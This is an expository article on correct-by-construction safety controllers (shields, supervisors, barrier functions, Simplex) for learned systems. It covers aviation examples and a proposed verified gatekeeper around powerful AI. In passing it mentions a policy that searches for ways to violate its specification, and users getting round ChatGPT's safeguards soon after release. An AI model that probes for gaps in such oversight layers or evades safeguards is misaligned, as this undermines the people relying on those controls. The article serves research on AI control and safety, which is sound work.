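# Correct-by-construction controllers as a safety layer for capable AI

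## How a safety controller is synthesised and what it guarantees

A correct-by-construction controller is a control program that an algorithm computes from a mathematical model of the program's environment and a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. The computation also proves that any controller it produces meets the requirement in every situation the model allows. Computer scientists have pursued the idea since the 1950s under the name "synthesis", and control engineers developed their own version in the 1980s, intended for factories and communication networks.

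A safety controller is useful alongside a learned system because learning alone doesn't guarantee safety. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so it has to try actions to find out what they do, and some of them will do harm. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that punishing unsafe actions during training does not rule them out afterwards either. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) judge in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that learned controllers are often too complex to be proved safe directly. The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and put a provably correct component, called a shield, between it and the world to block or replace unsafe actions as they arise. How far a shield could limit the behaviour of a very capable AI is disputed, and much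 of the dispute is about what exactly the proof covers.

### Policy, model, specification

The policy is the learned system that chooses the actions. It may be a small table of numbers or a language model running as an agent. The construction below is the same in either case, because no step uses the policy's internals.

The model describes the environment as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the states each action may lead to. In reinforcement learning, these outcomes usually have probabilities, and the model is called a Markov decision process. A shield often needs much less detail than the policy does. In Könighofer and colleagues' running example of a delivery drone, the shield's model can omit the temperature and the drone's destination because neither affects whether the drone hits a building. The model must still include every behaviour that could really occur,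 though it may also include behaviours that never do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought shields into reinforcement learning, requires the model to be conservative in this sense. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation.

The specification is a formal statement of acceptable behaviour. It is usually written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every moment from now on", so G(1 ≤ level ≤ 9) requires the level of a tank to stay between 1 and 9. The operator X means "at the next moment" and allows rules about sequences, such as a rule that a valve must keep its setting for three seconds after being switched.

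A specification can be a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, or a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Shields deal mainly with safety properties. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the idea of safety to Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness. Formally, a property is a safety property if any violation can be established from a finite record of the system's behaviour. "Every request gets an answer within five time units" is a safety property, although it sounds like a promise of something good, because once five units have passed without an answer, nothing later can undo the violation. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property because the drone may still arrive, however long it has wandered.

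A shield can support a liveness property without fully enforcing it. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before it arrives. The shield can keep the destination within reach, and the drone will then get there if the policy satisfies some assumption, such as occasionally trying a random action. The guarantee then depends on how the policy behaves, which is a real concession because the main attraction of the approach is its independence from the policy.

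Synthesis produces a controller directly from a specification, whereas verification, the more familiar use of formal methods, checks whether a finished controller meets one. In *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis*, Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues (2016) object that verification comes after most of the design effort has gone in, that engineers must return to the design after every error, and that a failed check does not give them a better design.

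What happens depends on the environment as well as the controller. For example, a tank might be required to stay at exactly level 5 while customers draw water at will. This requirement is consistent, because the customers might never draw any water, but no controller can guarantee it. Around 1989, several groups of computer scientists argued that synthesis for such systems is best understood as a game between the system and its environment. In this view, a specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does, and synthesis finds a controller exactly when such a strategy exists.

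### The safety game

In the game that Könighofer and colleagues define, the agent picks an action in each state, and the environment then picks the next state from the outcomes that the model allows for that action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state and wins if it never does. The environment can pick any allowed outcome, so one with a chance of one in a million counts the same as a likely one.

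Solving the game means finding the states from which the agent can go on avoiding trouble for ever. The algorithm works backwards from the disaster. Write Post(s, a) for the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s, and let D₀ be the set of unsafe states. Then repeat:

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ { s : for every action a, some state in Post(s, a) lies in Dᵢ }

Each pass adds to D the states in which every available action gives the environment a way into D. After n passes, D contains the states from which the environment can force a violation within n steps. Because the model has finitely many states, eventually a pass adds nothing, and the algorithm stops at this fixpoint. The running time is proportional to the size of the model's graph, which can be very large.

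In the drone example, cell 5B of the map holds a building, and a wind from the southwest can push the drone diagonally. From 4A, the cell diagonally below 5B, moving north and moving east can both end in 5B, so the first pass adds 4A to the dangerous cells. Further passes add cells from which the wind can carry the drone to 4A or a similar cell.

The states that remain outside D form the winning region, W. It has the property on which everything else rests: from any state in W there is at least one action all of whose possible outcomes lie in W again. (If there were none, the algorithm would have added the state to D.) The shield is then hardly more than a lookup table. In state s it permits the actions

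Allowed(s) = { a : Post(s, a) ⊆ W }

and no others.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the environment move first, which gives the agent slightly more information when it chooses an action. The order of moves matters when writing a concrete model because it determines whether the agent must choose before or after seeing the environment's move.

### A water tank

A small tank illustrates all of this. Its level runs from 0 (empty) to 10 (overflowing), and levels 1 to 9 are safe. At each step, a learned policy orders an inflow of either 0 or 2 units, which arrives one step later because the supply pipe is long. Customers then draw either 0 or 1 unit, and the policy must place its order before it observes this demand.

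A state is a pair (ℓ, p) of the tank's level and the pending inflow, since water may already be on its way. If the policy orders u and the demand turns out to be d, the next state is (ℓ + p − d, u). Nine safe levels and two possible pending inflows give 18 states.

On the first pass, the algorithm finds states in which the environment can cause a violation immediately. In (1,0), one unit of demand empties the tank. In (8,2), a step without demand brings the level to 10, and in (9,2), the level reaches 10 or more regardless of demand. All three states are lost because the policy's new order arrives too late to prevent a violation.

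The second pass asks whether there are further states in which both orders can lead to one of these three. State (2,0) comes close. Ordering 0 there may lead to (1,0). But ordering 2 leads to (2,2) or (1,2), and both are fine, so (2,0) survives. State (9,0) survives for the opposite reason: ordering 2 leads to (9,2) or (8,2), while ordering 0 leads to (9,0) or (8,0). No other state is any worse off, the pass adds nothing, and the algorithm stops with 15 states in the winning region. The finished shield looks like this:

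| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing pending | lost | only 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | only 0 | only 0 |
| 2 units pending | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | only 0 | only 0 | lost | lost |

The shield does not restrict the policy in ten of the fifteen states and allows only one order in the other five: (2,0), (6,2), (7,2), (8,0) and (9,0).

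A cruder safeguard would check only that the next level is safe. In (2,0) it would allow an order of 0, since the next level is 2 or 1 and both are within bounds. One step later the tank may be at (1,0), which is still within bounds, but no order can guarantee that it stays there. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before anything measurable has gone wrong.

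The shield also maintains the specification for absurd policies that have learned nothing about tanks. Suppose the policy orders 2 at every step, and the tank starts at (5,0) with a steady demand of 1. The tank passes through (4,2) and (5,2) to (6,2), where the shield changes the order to 0. This leads to (7,0), where the shield allows the next order of 2, and the tank returns to (6,2). From then on, the shield overrides every second order and the level alternates between 6 and 7. A policy that always orders 0 ends up in a similar cycle near the bottom of the tank, between (2,0) and (1,2).

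The example is a simplified version of one in Alshiekh and colleagues' paper, which uses a 100-litre hot-water tank whose inflow valve, once switched, must keep its setting for three seconds. Combining the specification with their model of the tank produced a game with 602 states. The resulting shield stops the policy from opening the valve when the water level is above 93. This limit follows from the fact that an open valve may let in 2 litres per second for three seconds while nothing flows out, and nobody wrote it into the specification.

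### Masking actions and replacing them

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a set of permitted actions to choose from. Programmers call this masking, and several standard learning algorithms have versions that accept a mask. A post-shield checks the action the policy proposes, passes it on if it is safe, and substitutes another if it is not. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines a pre-shield as a function from a state to a set of actions, and a post-shield as a function from a state and a proposed action to a single action. In tank state (8,0), the pre-shield permits only the order 0, while the post-shield changes a proposed order of 2 to 0.

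For a finished policy, the choice is mostly one of convenience. A post-shield works on any policy, including one that doesn't accept a mask and will not be trained further. The choice matters more during training, because the shield breaks the link between the action the policy proposed and what happened next. If the policy orders 2, the shield executes 0 and a reward arrives, the trainer has to decide which order to credit. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two rules. The trainer can penalise the proposed action, or can credit it with the reward that the substitute earned. Under the second rule, the policy has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even under the first, there is no assurance that the final policy won't propose them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training under either rule, and the policy's safe record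 behind the shield is not evidence of how it would act without one.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, permitting it would carry a non-zero risk of violation, however well the policy behaved afterwards. A vaguer model is consistent with more environments, so the shield has to block more actions.

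Worst-case reasoning can be too restrictive. A drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough, so a shield that requires certainty would keep it on the ground. For such cases researchers return to probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The shield permits every action whose risk is below a threshold, or the least risky action if none qualifies.

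This weakens the guarantee by more than the threshold suggests, because the shield evaluates each action on the assumption that the agent then behaves as safely as it can. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of four steps. At each step a risky action leads to disaster with probability 0.1 and a safe action never does, and the specification allows a total risk of 0.1. At every step, one risky action followed by safe ones stays within the limit, so the shield permits the risky action every time. A policy that always takes it leads to disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34 per cent. An absolute shield does not let risk build up in this way. Stricter threshold rules take account of risks already run, but Könighofer and colleagues describe them as conservative and hard to compute.

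### Supervisors and uncontrollable events

Control engineers reached much the same construction by studying discrete event systems. These are plants that move from state to state as events occur, such as a machine starting, a part arriving or a packet going missing. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), Ramadge and Wonham proposed describing such a plant by its language L, the set of all event sequences it can produce. The engineer specifies a smaller language K of acceptable sequences. A supervisor watches the events and may disable some of them to keep the plant within K.

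It cannot disable all of them. Ramadge and Wonham divide events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones such as a breakdown, which it cannot. Whether K is attainable then depends on a single condition, which *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2017) writes compactly as

K̄ Σᵤ꜀ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

Here K̄ is the set of all beginnings of acceptable sequences and Σᵤ꜀ is the set of uncontrollable events. The condition means that if the plant has behaved acceptably so far and an uncontrollable event can occur next, the result must still be acceptable. Engineers call K controllable when it meets this condition. If K also contains all its own beginnings, a supervisor exists that confines the plant to exactly K. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the theorem for a supervisor that sees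 only some of the events. In that case K must also be observable, which means roughly that two histories that look alike to the supervisor never require different decisions.

K is often not controllable. The best substitute is the largest controllable language inside K, called the supremal controllable sublanguage, which exists because unions of controllable languages are controllable. Wonham and Ramadge's *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* shows how to compute it for finite-state plants. The method starts from K and repeatedly applies an operator that removes the sequences that violate controllability, until nothing changes. This is the backward pass of the safety game, with sequences in place of states. The result can be empty, in which case no supervisor can keep the plant within K.

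In the tank, orders are controllable events and demands are uncontrollable. Let K contain every sequence that keeps the level between 1 and 9. K fails the test because in state (1,0) the uncontrollable event "demand 1" leads out of K. A supervisor could keep the tank safe in (1,0) by disabling both orders, so that the process halts and no demand follows. But the theory also requires non-blockingness, which means it must remain possible to complete a task from every state the plant reaches. If returning to (5,0) counts as completing a task, halting in (1,0) violates this requirement, so the supervisor must keep the plant out of that state. The computation then ends with the same 15 states and the same permitted orders as the shield.

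*The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, a 1989 survey by Ramadge and Wonham, gives the example of a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The rooms are joined by one-way doors, some for the cat and some for the mouse, and the supervisor can shut all of them except one of the cat's. It must keep the two animals from ever being in the same room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to where they started. The synthesised supervisor needs only two internal states. Once either animal leaves its room, the supervisor keeps the other shut in, and it lets the mouse visit only those rooms from which it can get back.

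A classical supervisor can disable events but cannot make one happen, which corresponds to a pre-shield. A post-shield can also replace the policy's action with one of its own. Ehlers and colleagues prove that for safety combined with non-blockingness there is always a single most permissive supervisor, provided any exists, whereas synthesis for richer specifications offers no such unique best solution. For plain safety, a designer therefore never has to choose between shields that each allow something the other forbids.

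### Continuous systems

The distinction between "not yet in violation" and "still able to avoid one" also applies to systems with continuous states, such as cars and aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues explain it with a car driving towards a wall. Their constraint set contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is still in this set, but it can no longer avoid a crash. The safe set contains only the states from which the brakes can still prevent one. If the car can decelerate by at most one unit, its speed at distance x from the wall must not exceed √(2x), so at distance 8 the limit is 4. The largest safe set that any controller could maintain is called the viability kernel, the continuous counterpart of the winning region.

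A control barrier function turns the safe set into a rule for individual actions. Let h be a smooth function that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, and let the system obey ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the control input. Following Ames and colleagues, h is a control barrier function if in every state there is an admissible input u with

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

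where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that input, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set the right-hand side is strongly negative, and h may fall fast. On the edge it is zero, and h may not fall at all.

If a tank fills continuously and its level must not rise above 9, h can be 9 − level and α(h) can be h. The inequality then limits the net inflow to 9 − level, which is 4 units at level 5, 1 unit at level 8 and nothing at level 9. When a policy's proposed input violates the inequality, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, to find the closest permitted input. For example, it reduces a proposed net inflow of 2 at level 8 to 1.

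Ames and colleagues show that, under mild smoothness conditions, any controller that respects the inequality keeps the system in the safe set permanently, and brings it back if noise pushes it out. The discrete shield does not provide for such recovery. However, someone has to find h, which is as much work as finding the winning region, and h must account for the actuators' limits. For the car, distance to the wall alone would not work as h, because when the car is close to the wall and moving fast, no available braking force can satisfy the inequality.

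The Simplex design avoids some of that work by pairing the high-performance controller, here the learned policy, with a simple backup controller that engineers already trust. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a switching rule that predicts the next state under the proposed input, passes the input on if that state lies in the safe set, and otherwise uses the backup's input. The safe set need not be known in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that simulates the backup controller forward from the predicted state and checks that it would bring the vehicle to a known safe condition without breaking a constraint on the way. That condition can be standing still for a car or circling in clear air for an aeroplane. The simulation takes less computation than finding the whole safe region, but a long forecast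 is more sensitive to noise, and checking a finite number of moments does not strictly prove that the path is safe between them.

How much freedom the policy keeps depends on the backup. In the discrete tank, a very simple backup that orders 2 in state (2,0) and 0 everywhere else keeps the tank within bounds from all 15 winning states, so a Simplex filter built on it would permit exactly what the shield permits. An equally plausible backup that orders 2 whenever the level is 6 or lower protects no state. Demand can always bring the tank to (6,2), where this rule orders 2 again, and two steps without demand then raise the level to 10, which is out of bounds.

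Simplex is still in everyday use. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as one of the foundations of current safety filters for self-driving cars, most of which guard against collisions and leaving the drivable area. Its framework applies the same kind of filter to higher-level commands, checking whether the vehicle could still pass its checkpoints within its remaining budget if it followed a command.

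### The form of the guarantee

All these constructions support the same theorem, and in the discrete case it takes only a few lines. Suppose that

1. the system starts in a state inside the winning region W;
2. whatever the real environment does in response to an action is among the outcomes the model allows;
3. every action that reaches the environment is one that the shield permits in the current state.

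Then the system satisfies the specification at every step, whatever the policy. The proof is by induction. The first state is in W by assumption. If the current state is in W, the shield permits at least one action, every outcome the model allows for a permitted action is in W, and the real outcome is one of these. So the next state is also in W, which contains no unsafe states.

The second condition applies to observations as well as physics. A shield must identify the current state of the model, and in Pranger and Könighofer's software the user supplies a function that translates the agent's raw observations into that state. If a gauge reads 4 when the level is 2, the shield looks up the wrong column of the table and permits an order it should have blocked. Alshiekh and colleagues build the condition into the game. If the environment does something the model excludes, the system wins the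 play and the shield has no further requirements to meet. A single step with a demand of 2 in state (2,0) would therefore empty the tank even though the shield worked as designed.

None of the conditions involves the policy. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof therefore gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when a new version replaces the old one. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), obtain the same result in a different way. They prove a simple controller safe with a theorem prover, derive from the proof a monitor that restricts what a learning agent may do, and show that the agent stays safe under any policy it may learn, as long as the differential equations in the model are accurate. If the model covers reality and every action passes through the shield, the specification holds even for a policy that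 is badly trained or searches for ways to violate it. The policy may still be useless, since the theorem concerns only the specification.

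## The case for shields in well-modelled domains

Researchers who build shields value them mainly for this independence from the policy. Bettina Könighofer, Roderick Bloem, Nils Jansen, Sebastian Junges and Stefan Pranger propose that a neural network learn to do the task well while a shield keeps its actions safe. They argue that networks learn excellent approximations of things nobody fully understands but offer no guarantees, while deductive methods offer guarantees but perform less well and can handle only smaller problems. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer arrived at a similar design through theorem proving, as did Jaime Fisac and co-workers through a Bayesian method that gives safety guarantees for robots.

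These researchers argue for shields in domains that people understand well enough to state the dangers formally and to model how the environment responds to each action. They argue that a shield in such a domain gives an assurance that testing and training cannot, and that it usually reduces the policy's performance only slightly.

### Separating safety from performance

One argument for shields is that the alternatives are weak. Fulton and Platzer consider self-driving cars too complex for testing alone to establish their safety. Training doesn't guarantee safety either, whether designers adjust the reward or add a separate measure of unsafe behaviour that the agent must keep low.

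Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* why verifying the network itself is hard. Tools that analyse a network in isolation can handle fairly large networks, but they can't show whether a robot arm will hit somebody, because that also depends on the arm and its surroundings. Tools that analyse the network together with its environment can in practice cover only seconds of operation, which is little use for a flight of several hours.

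A shield avoids these difficulties because a safety argument usually needs much less detail than good performance does. Fulton and Platzer's example is a car on a straight road with an obstacle ahead. At each decision the car either accelerates at a rate A or brakes at a rate B, and up to T seconds may pass before it can decide again. An unpredictable disturbance can add up to d to its acceleration at any time. If the car's speed is v, accelerating is safe when

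gap > vT + (A + d)T²/2 + (v + (A + d)T)² / 2(B − d)

Suppose a car is travelling at 9 metres per second, can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared and brake at 5, and its controller makes a decision every second. If the car accelerates, it covers 9 + 1.5 = 10.5 metres before the next decision and then needs 14.4 metres to stop. The safety layer therefore permits acceleration only if the gap exceeds 24.9 metres. If the car brakes at once, it needs only 81/10 = 8.1 metres to stop, so the safety layer permits only braking when the gap is between 8.1 and 24.9 metres.

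Once Fulton and Platzer have proved a rule of this kind, they can leave the other decisions to the learner, which may be optimised for fuel economy or a smoother ride. The proof doesn't depend on the learner's goal, so it stays valid when that goal changes.

The guarantee also applies from the first step of training, when an agent that learns by trial and error knows least about what its actions do. Alshiekh and colleagues' definition of safe reinforcement learning requires the agent to satisfy the specification both during and after learning. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) presents a method that guarantees safety in both phases if the designer knows the safety-relevant dynamics. As long as the shield corrects actions by a fixed rule, the shield and the environment together form a Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm that provably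 converges on such processes still converges behind the shield.

### The first experiments

In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues presented some of the earliest experiments with shielded learners, all in small simulated worlds. In two of the experiments, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order. On a 9 by 9 grid, it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. On a 15 by 9 grid, it had to avoid walls and another moving agent. Only the unshielded learners violated these rules, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

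The speedup depended on how training used the shield's corrections. Some learners submitted a ranked list of three actions and the shield executed the first safe one, so each step taught the learner about several actions. On the larger grid, only the learner that submitted three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. The other shielded learners settled on a worse one. On the smaller grid, an unshielded learner with heavy penalties for unsafe actions never matched the shielded learner's reward.

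In a third experiment, a neural network learned to drive a car clockwise round a block. The network received the car's position and heading, but the shield needed only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In the hot-water tank experiment, all the learners found the best policy, but those with a shield found it sooner than those without.

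The last test used *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield made the submarine obey the oxygen rule and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it had plenty of oxygen. It enforced both rules without changing the score. The network learned from images of the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the game's memory. A physical submarine would need a reliable sensor for each of these, so the experiment avoided one of the harder parts of the problem.

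### Two delivery drones

Könighofer and colleagues published two newer demonstrations in November 2025, both with a simulated drone that delivers packages on a grid. In one, a second drone shares the airspace. The shield's model treats it as an enemy trying to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however the second drone behaves. The learner is a standard algorithm with default settings, in a version that accepts a mask of forbidden actions. It receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step.

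The shielded drone never collided with anything, and over five runs it learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone needed. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions too, and ended with about the same reward. The theorem already guarantees safety when the world behaves as the model assumes, as this simulation does, so the faster learning is the more informative result. The shielded drone learned faster because the shield already handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

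The other demonstration replaces the second drone with wind. Each cell has its own wind direction, and on each move there is a 5 per cent chance that the wind pushes the drone that way. The shield blocks a move if the risk of hitting a building within the next 20 steps exceeds a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues compared thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 with no shield.

Lower risk thresholds meant fewer crashes during training, as expected, but the drone learned faster and earned more reward with a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 than with a threshold of 0 or no shield. The routes it learned explain the difference. Without a shield, the drone took the shortest path, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a threshold of 0.03 or 0.05, it could still fly between the buildings, but a little further from the walls, while a threshold of 0 forced it to go all the way round.

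Fulton and Platzer would object to the thresholds. They argue that a safety case cannot ignore a disturbance just because its probability is only 5 per cent, since it may still occur during a long drive. That concern applies here, because a drone that makes 20 moves, each with a 5 per cent chance of a gust, has a 64 per cent chance of meeting at least one. But most gusts do no harm, because the drone is seldom close enough to a building. Whether the detour is worth making depends on how bad a crash would be. In the simulation, the experimenters chose the penalty for a crash, and a large enough penalty would favour the detour.

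### How a shield changes learning

In the water tank example, the shield speeds up learning by leaving the learner fewer combinations to try. With 18 states and two possible orders, there are 36 combinations. The shield keeps the tank out of the three lost states and forbids one order in each of five others, which leaves 25.

The same shield can also reduce the reward a policy earns. Suppose that customers actually draw exactly 1 unit at every step, although the model still allows for a demand of 0 or 1, and that the policy earns more reward the fuller the tank is. Without a shield, the best policy orders 2 units every second step and keeps the level alternating between 8 and 9. The shield forbids this because the tank would overflow if demand ever paused. With the shield, the highest level any policy can sustain alternates between 6 and 7, which is two units lower.

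Könighofer and colleagues concede that shields can also slow learning. An agent that never enters unsafe states may learn less about its task, because visiting them can help it generalise. A restrictive shield may also keep it from exploring enough to find the best policy, and a post-shield that keeps replacing its actions may disturb training further. One remedy they mention is a threshold that starts strict and loosens as the agent improves.

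Mitsch's related objection is that shielding confines the learner to options that engineers have already designed and verified. He also thinks a safety layer should not intervene often. He proposes measuring how far each action is from the edge of what the proof permits and including that margin in the reward. The policy would then learn to keep clear of the edge, and the safety layer would seldom have to act.

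### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Aviation has systems that resemble shields and guard against much more serious accidents. They differ in how much proof stands behind them.

ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's next-generation system for preventing mid-air collisions, advises pilots to climb or descend. Its designers computed most of its logic from a model. They described an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, assigned penalties to the possible events, and solved for the advice with the lowest expected penalty, which is stored in a large lookup table. This is synthesis in a broad sense, but the computation balances safety against a low rate of alerts. Unlike solving a safety game, it does not prove that the advice avoids a collision whenever some advice could.

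Formal analysis later showed that it sometimes did not. Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, worked with the version current in May 2016. The analysis had found that in some states ACAS X gave advice that a pilot could follow correctly and still collide, even though other advice was certain to prevent a collision under the model's assumptions. They attribute some of the system's safety problems to noisy tracking. In one encounter, the true horizontal distance between the aircraft fell from 600 to 500 feet while the tracker showed it rising from 50 to 800. Later versions of ACAS X have more stable tracking as a result of their work.

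They then built a safety controller out of the proofs. It has seven plans, each consisting of one or two standard instructions, such as "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more" followed by a stronger version. For each plan, it computes the smallest vertical separation that could result, allowing for a pilot who takes five seconds to react and an intruder that accelerates up or down within known limits. The proof assistant Coq checked that this computation is correct. The controller leaves the main system alone as long as a safe plan will still be available at the next decision. If no plan guarantees 100 feet of separation, it picks the one with the largest worst-case separation.

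Kouskoulas and colleagues tested the safety controller in simulated encounters that pass through the dangerous states. ACAS X alone had near-collisions in about 90 per cent of these encounters. When the sensor noise stayed within what the proofs assumed, the safety controller eliminated near-collisions. With the noisy tracking data, which violated that assumption, the combined system still had near-collisions in about 45 per cent of encounters. The safety controller did better on its own than in the combined system, because there it could only add weight to ACAS X's preferences, not override them.

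They also simulated 500,000 encounters typical of US airspace. The probability of a near-collision was 2.78 in 10,000 with the older TCAS system, 1.69 with ACAS X and 1.63 with ACAS X and the safety controller. Adding the controller reduced the probability by only 3.6 per cent, because typical traffic hardly ever enters the states in question. This is good evidence for the shield-builders' view of testing, since half a million ordinary encounters would barely have revealed a flaw that formal analysis found. The 45 per cent figure is equally good evidence that a proof loses much of its value when the sensors perform worse than it assumes.

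### Ground collision and AI pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed it with Lockheed Martin and NASA, and the Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014. It works much like a Simplex design in which the untrusted controller is a human pilot. According to AFRL, the system combines GPS with a digital terrain map, projects the aircraft's path, and takes over at the last instant if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Air Combat Command lists as a design requirement that the system activate only when a collision would otherwise follow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove the same property, minimal interference, for their shields.

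Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to the kind of accident Auto GCAS addresses, in which a pilot flies into the ground, often after losing consciousness or becoming disoriented. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* (undated) credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of such fatal crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated that count in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would install the system on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

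The case for Auto GCAS rests on flight tests and this service record. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* credits a flight test squadron with having "tested and proved" the system, but "proved" here means shown to work in flight tests, not formally verified. The saves are therefore evidence that a simple, independent layer can rescue an aircraft from a failing controller, but they are not evidence about controller synthesis.

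They also show how much depends on the domain. Engineers can map mountains in advance, but AFRL's companion system for avoiding mid-air collisions has to track other aircraft as they move, which proved harder. The system passed a flight test programme in 2017. Some years later the avoidance algorithm was ready, but there was still no data link fast and secure enough to tell each aircraft where the others were.

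Learned policies now fly fighter aircraft too. AI algorithms flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in close-range combat exercises against a human pilot in 2023 and 2024, and on intercepts in 2026. *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercept* (Bailey, 2026) reports that a companion programme, Have Holidays, tested an outside developer's autonomous agent on the aircraft, along with "enhanced autonomy safety rules". Shield researchers recommend this arrangement, in which separate rules surround a learned policy. But a flight test does not show that anyone synthesised the rules from a model or proved them correct.

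### What the researchers concede

Könighofer and colleagues call the existing uses of shielded learning first steps. Researchers applied it to computer games first, and only recently to robots and self-driving cars. One obstacle is that a realistic model may be too large to solve, even when it includes only what matters for safety. When several agents each see only part of the situation, most verification problems are also undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve them in general. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that people often find a synthesised shield's decisions as hard to interpret as those of the network it guards.

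Perception is a more basic difficulty. A shield can keep a system out of every state that its model marks as a collision, but it cannot ensure that a camera recognises a pedestrian. Fulton and Platzer note that nobody has yet found a way to formally specify correct perception. They also acknowledge that their guarantee holds only while the model matches the system's actual behaviour. Their software compares the observed motion with the model's equations on every cycle. If the two disagree, the basic algorithm lets the learner take any action, because the actions listed as safe are no longer proven safe. A refined version rewards the learner for returning to conditions that the model describes, which worked quickly in their experiments but carries no guarantee.

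The systems in this section are all far from general agents. Each guards against one or two kinds of accident that engineers can define by quantities such as position, speed or oxygen. Each chooses among a few actions whose physical effects people have studied for decades, or whose effects a programmer wrote into a simulator. A language-model agent that runs code, sends messages and buys things can take a vast range of actions, whose consequences depend on other people and software. Alshiekh and colleagues name the need for a model as the main drawback of their method and think it unavoidable. If the safety of an action depends on the situation, something has to represent which actions are unsafe in which situations. For a general agent, that would mean modelling how people and software respond to what it does.

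## The case for a verified gatekeeper around powerful AI

Another group of researchers wants to build models of that kind for much more capable AI, and to use AI to build them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a powerful AI should act on the world only through a gatekeeper, a component that lets an output take effect only if it comes with a checked proof that it meets a formal specification, or a proved bound on the risk that it does not. The seventeen authors include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Sanjit Seshia, a specialist in formal verification. They think such guarantees may be necessary for AI that could cause a catastrophe, because testing cannot provide them.

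### What testing cannot rule out

Developers mostly check a new AI model in two ways. They measure how often its answers to a fixed set of prompts are unsafe, or they ask skilled people to provoke the worst answers they can, which is called red-teaming. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) points out that either method can reveal a problem, but that finding none gives little confidence. Users will write prompts that nobody tried and build the model into programs that call it repeatedly, which creates far more situations than anyone could test. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Go programs that beat every human still have surprising weaknesses, and in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) takes this as a sign that a good benchmark score rules out little.

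Testing can support an estimate of a system's failure rate as long as conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. That conclusion is generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of passing this test. The estimated rate may also stop applying once human drivers get used to self-driving cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

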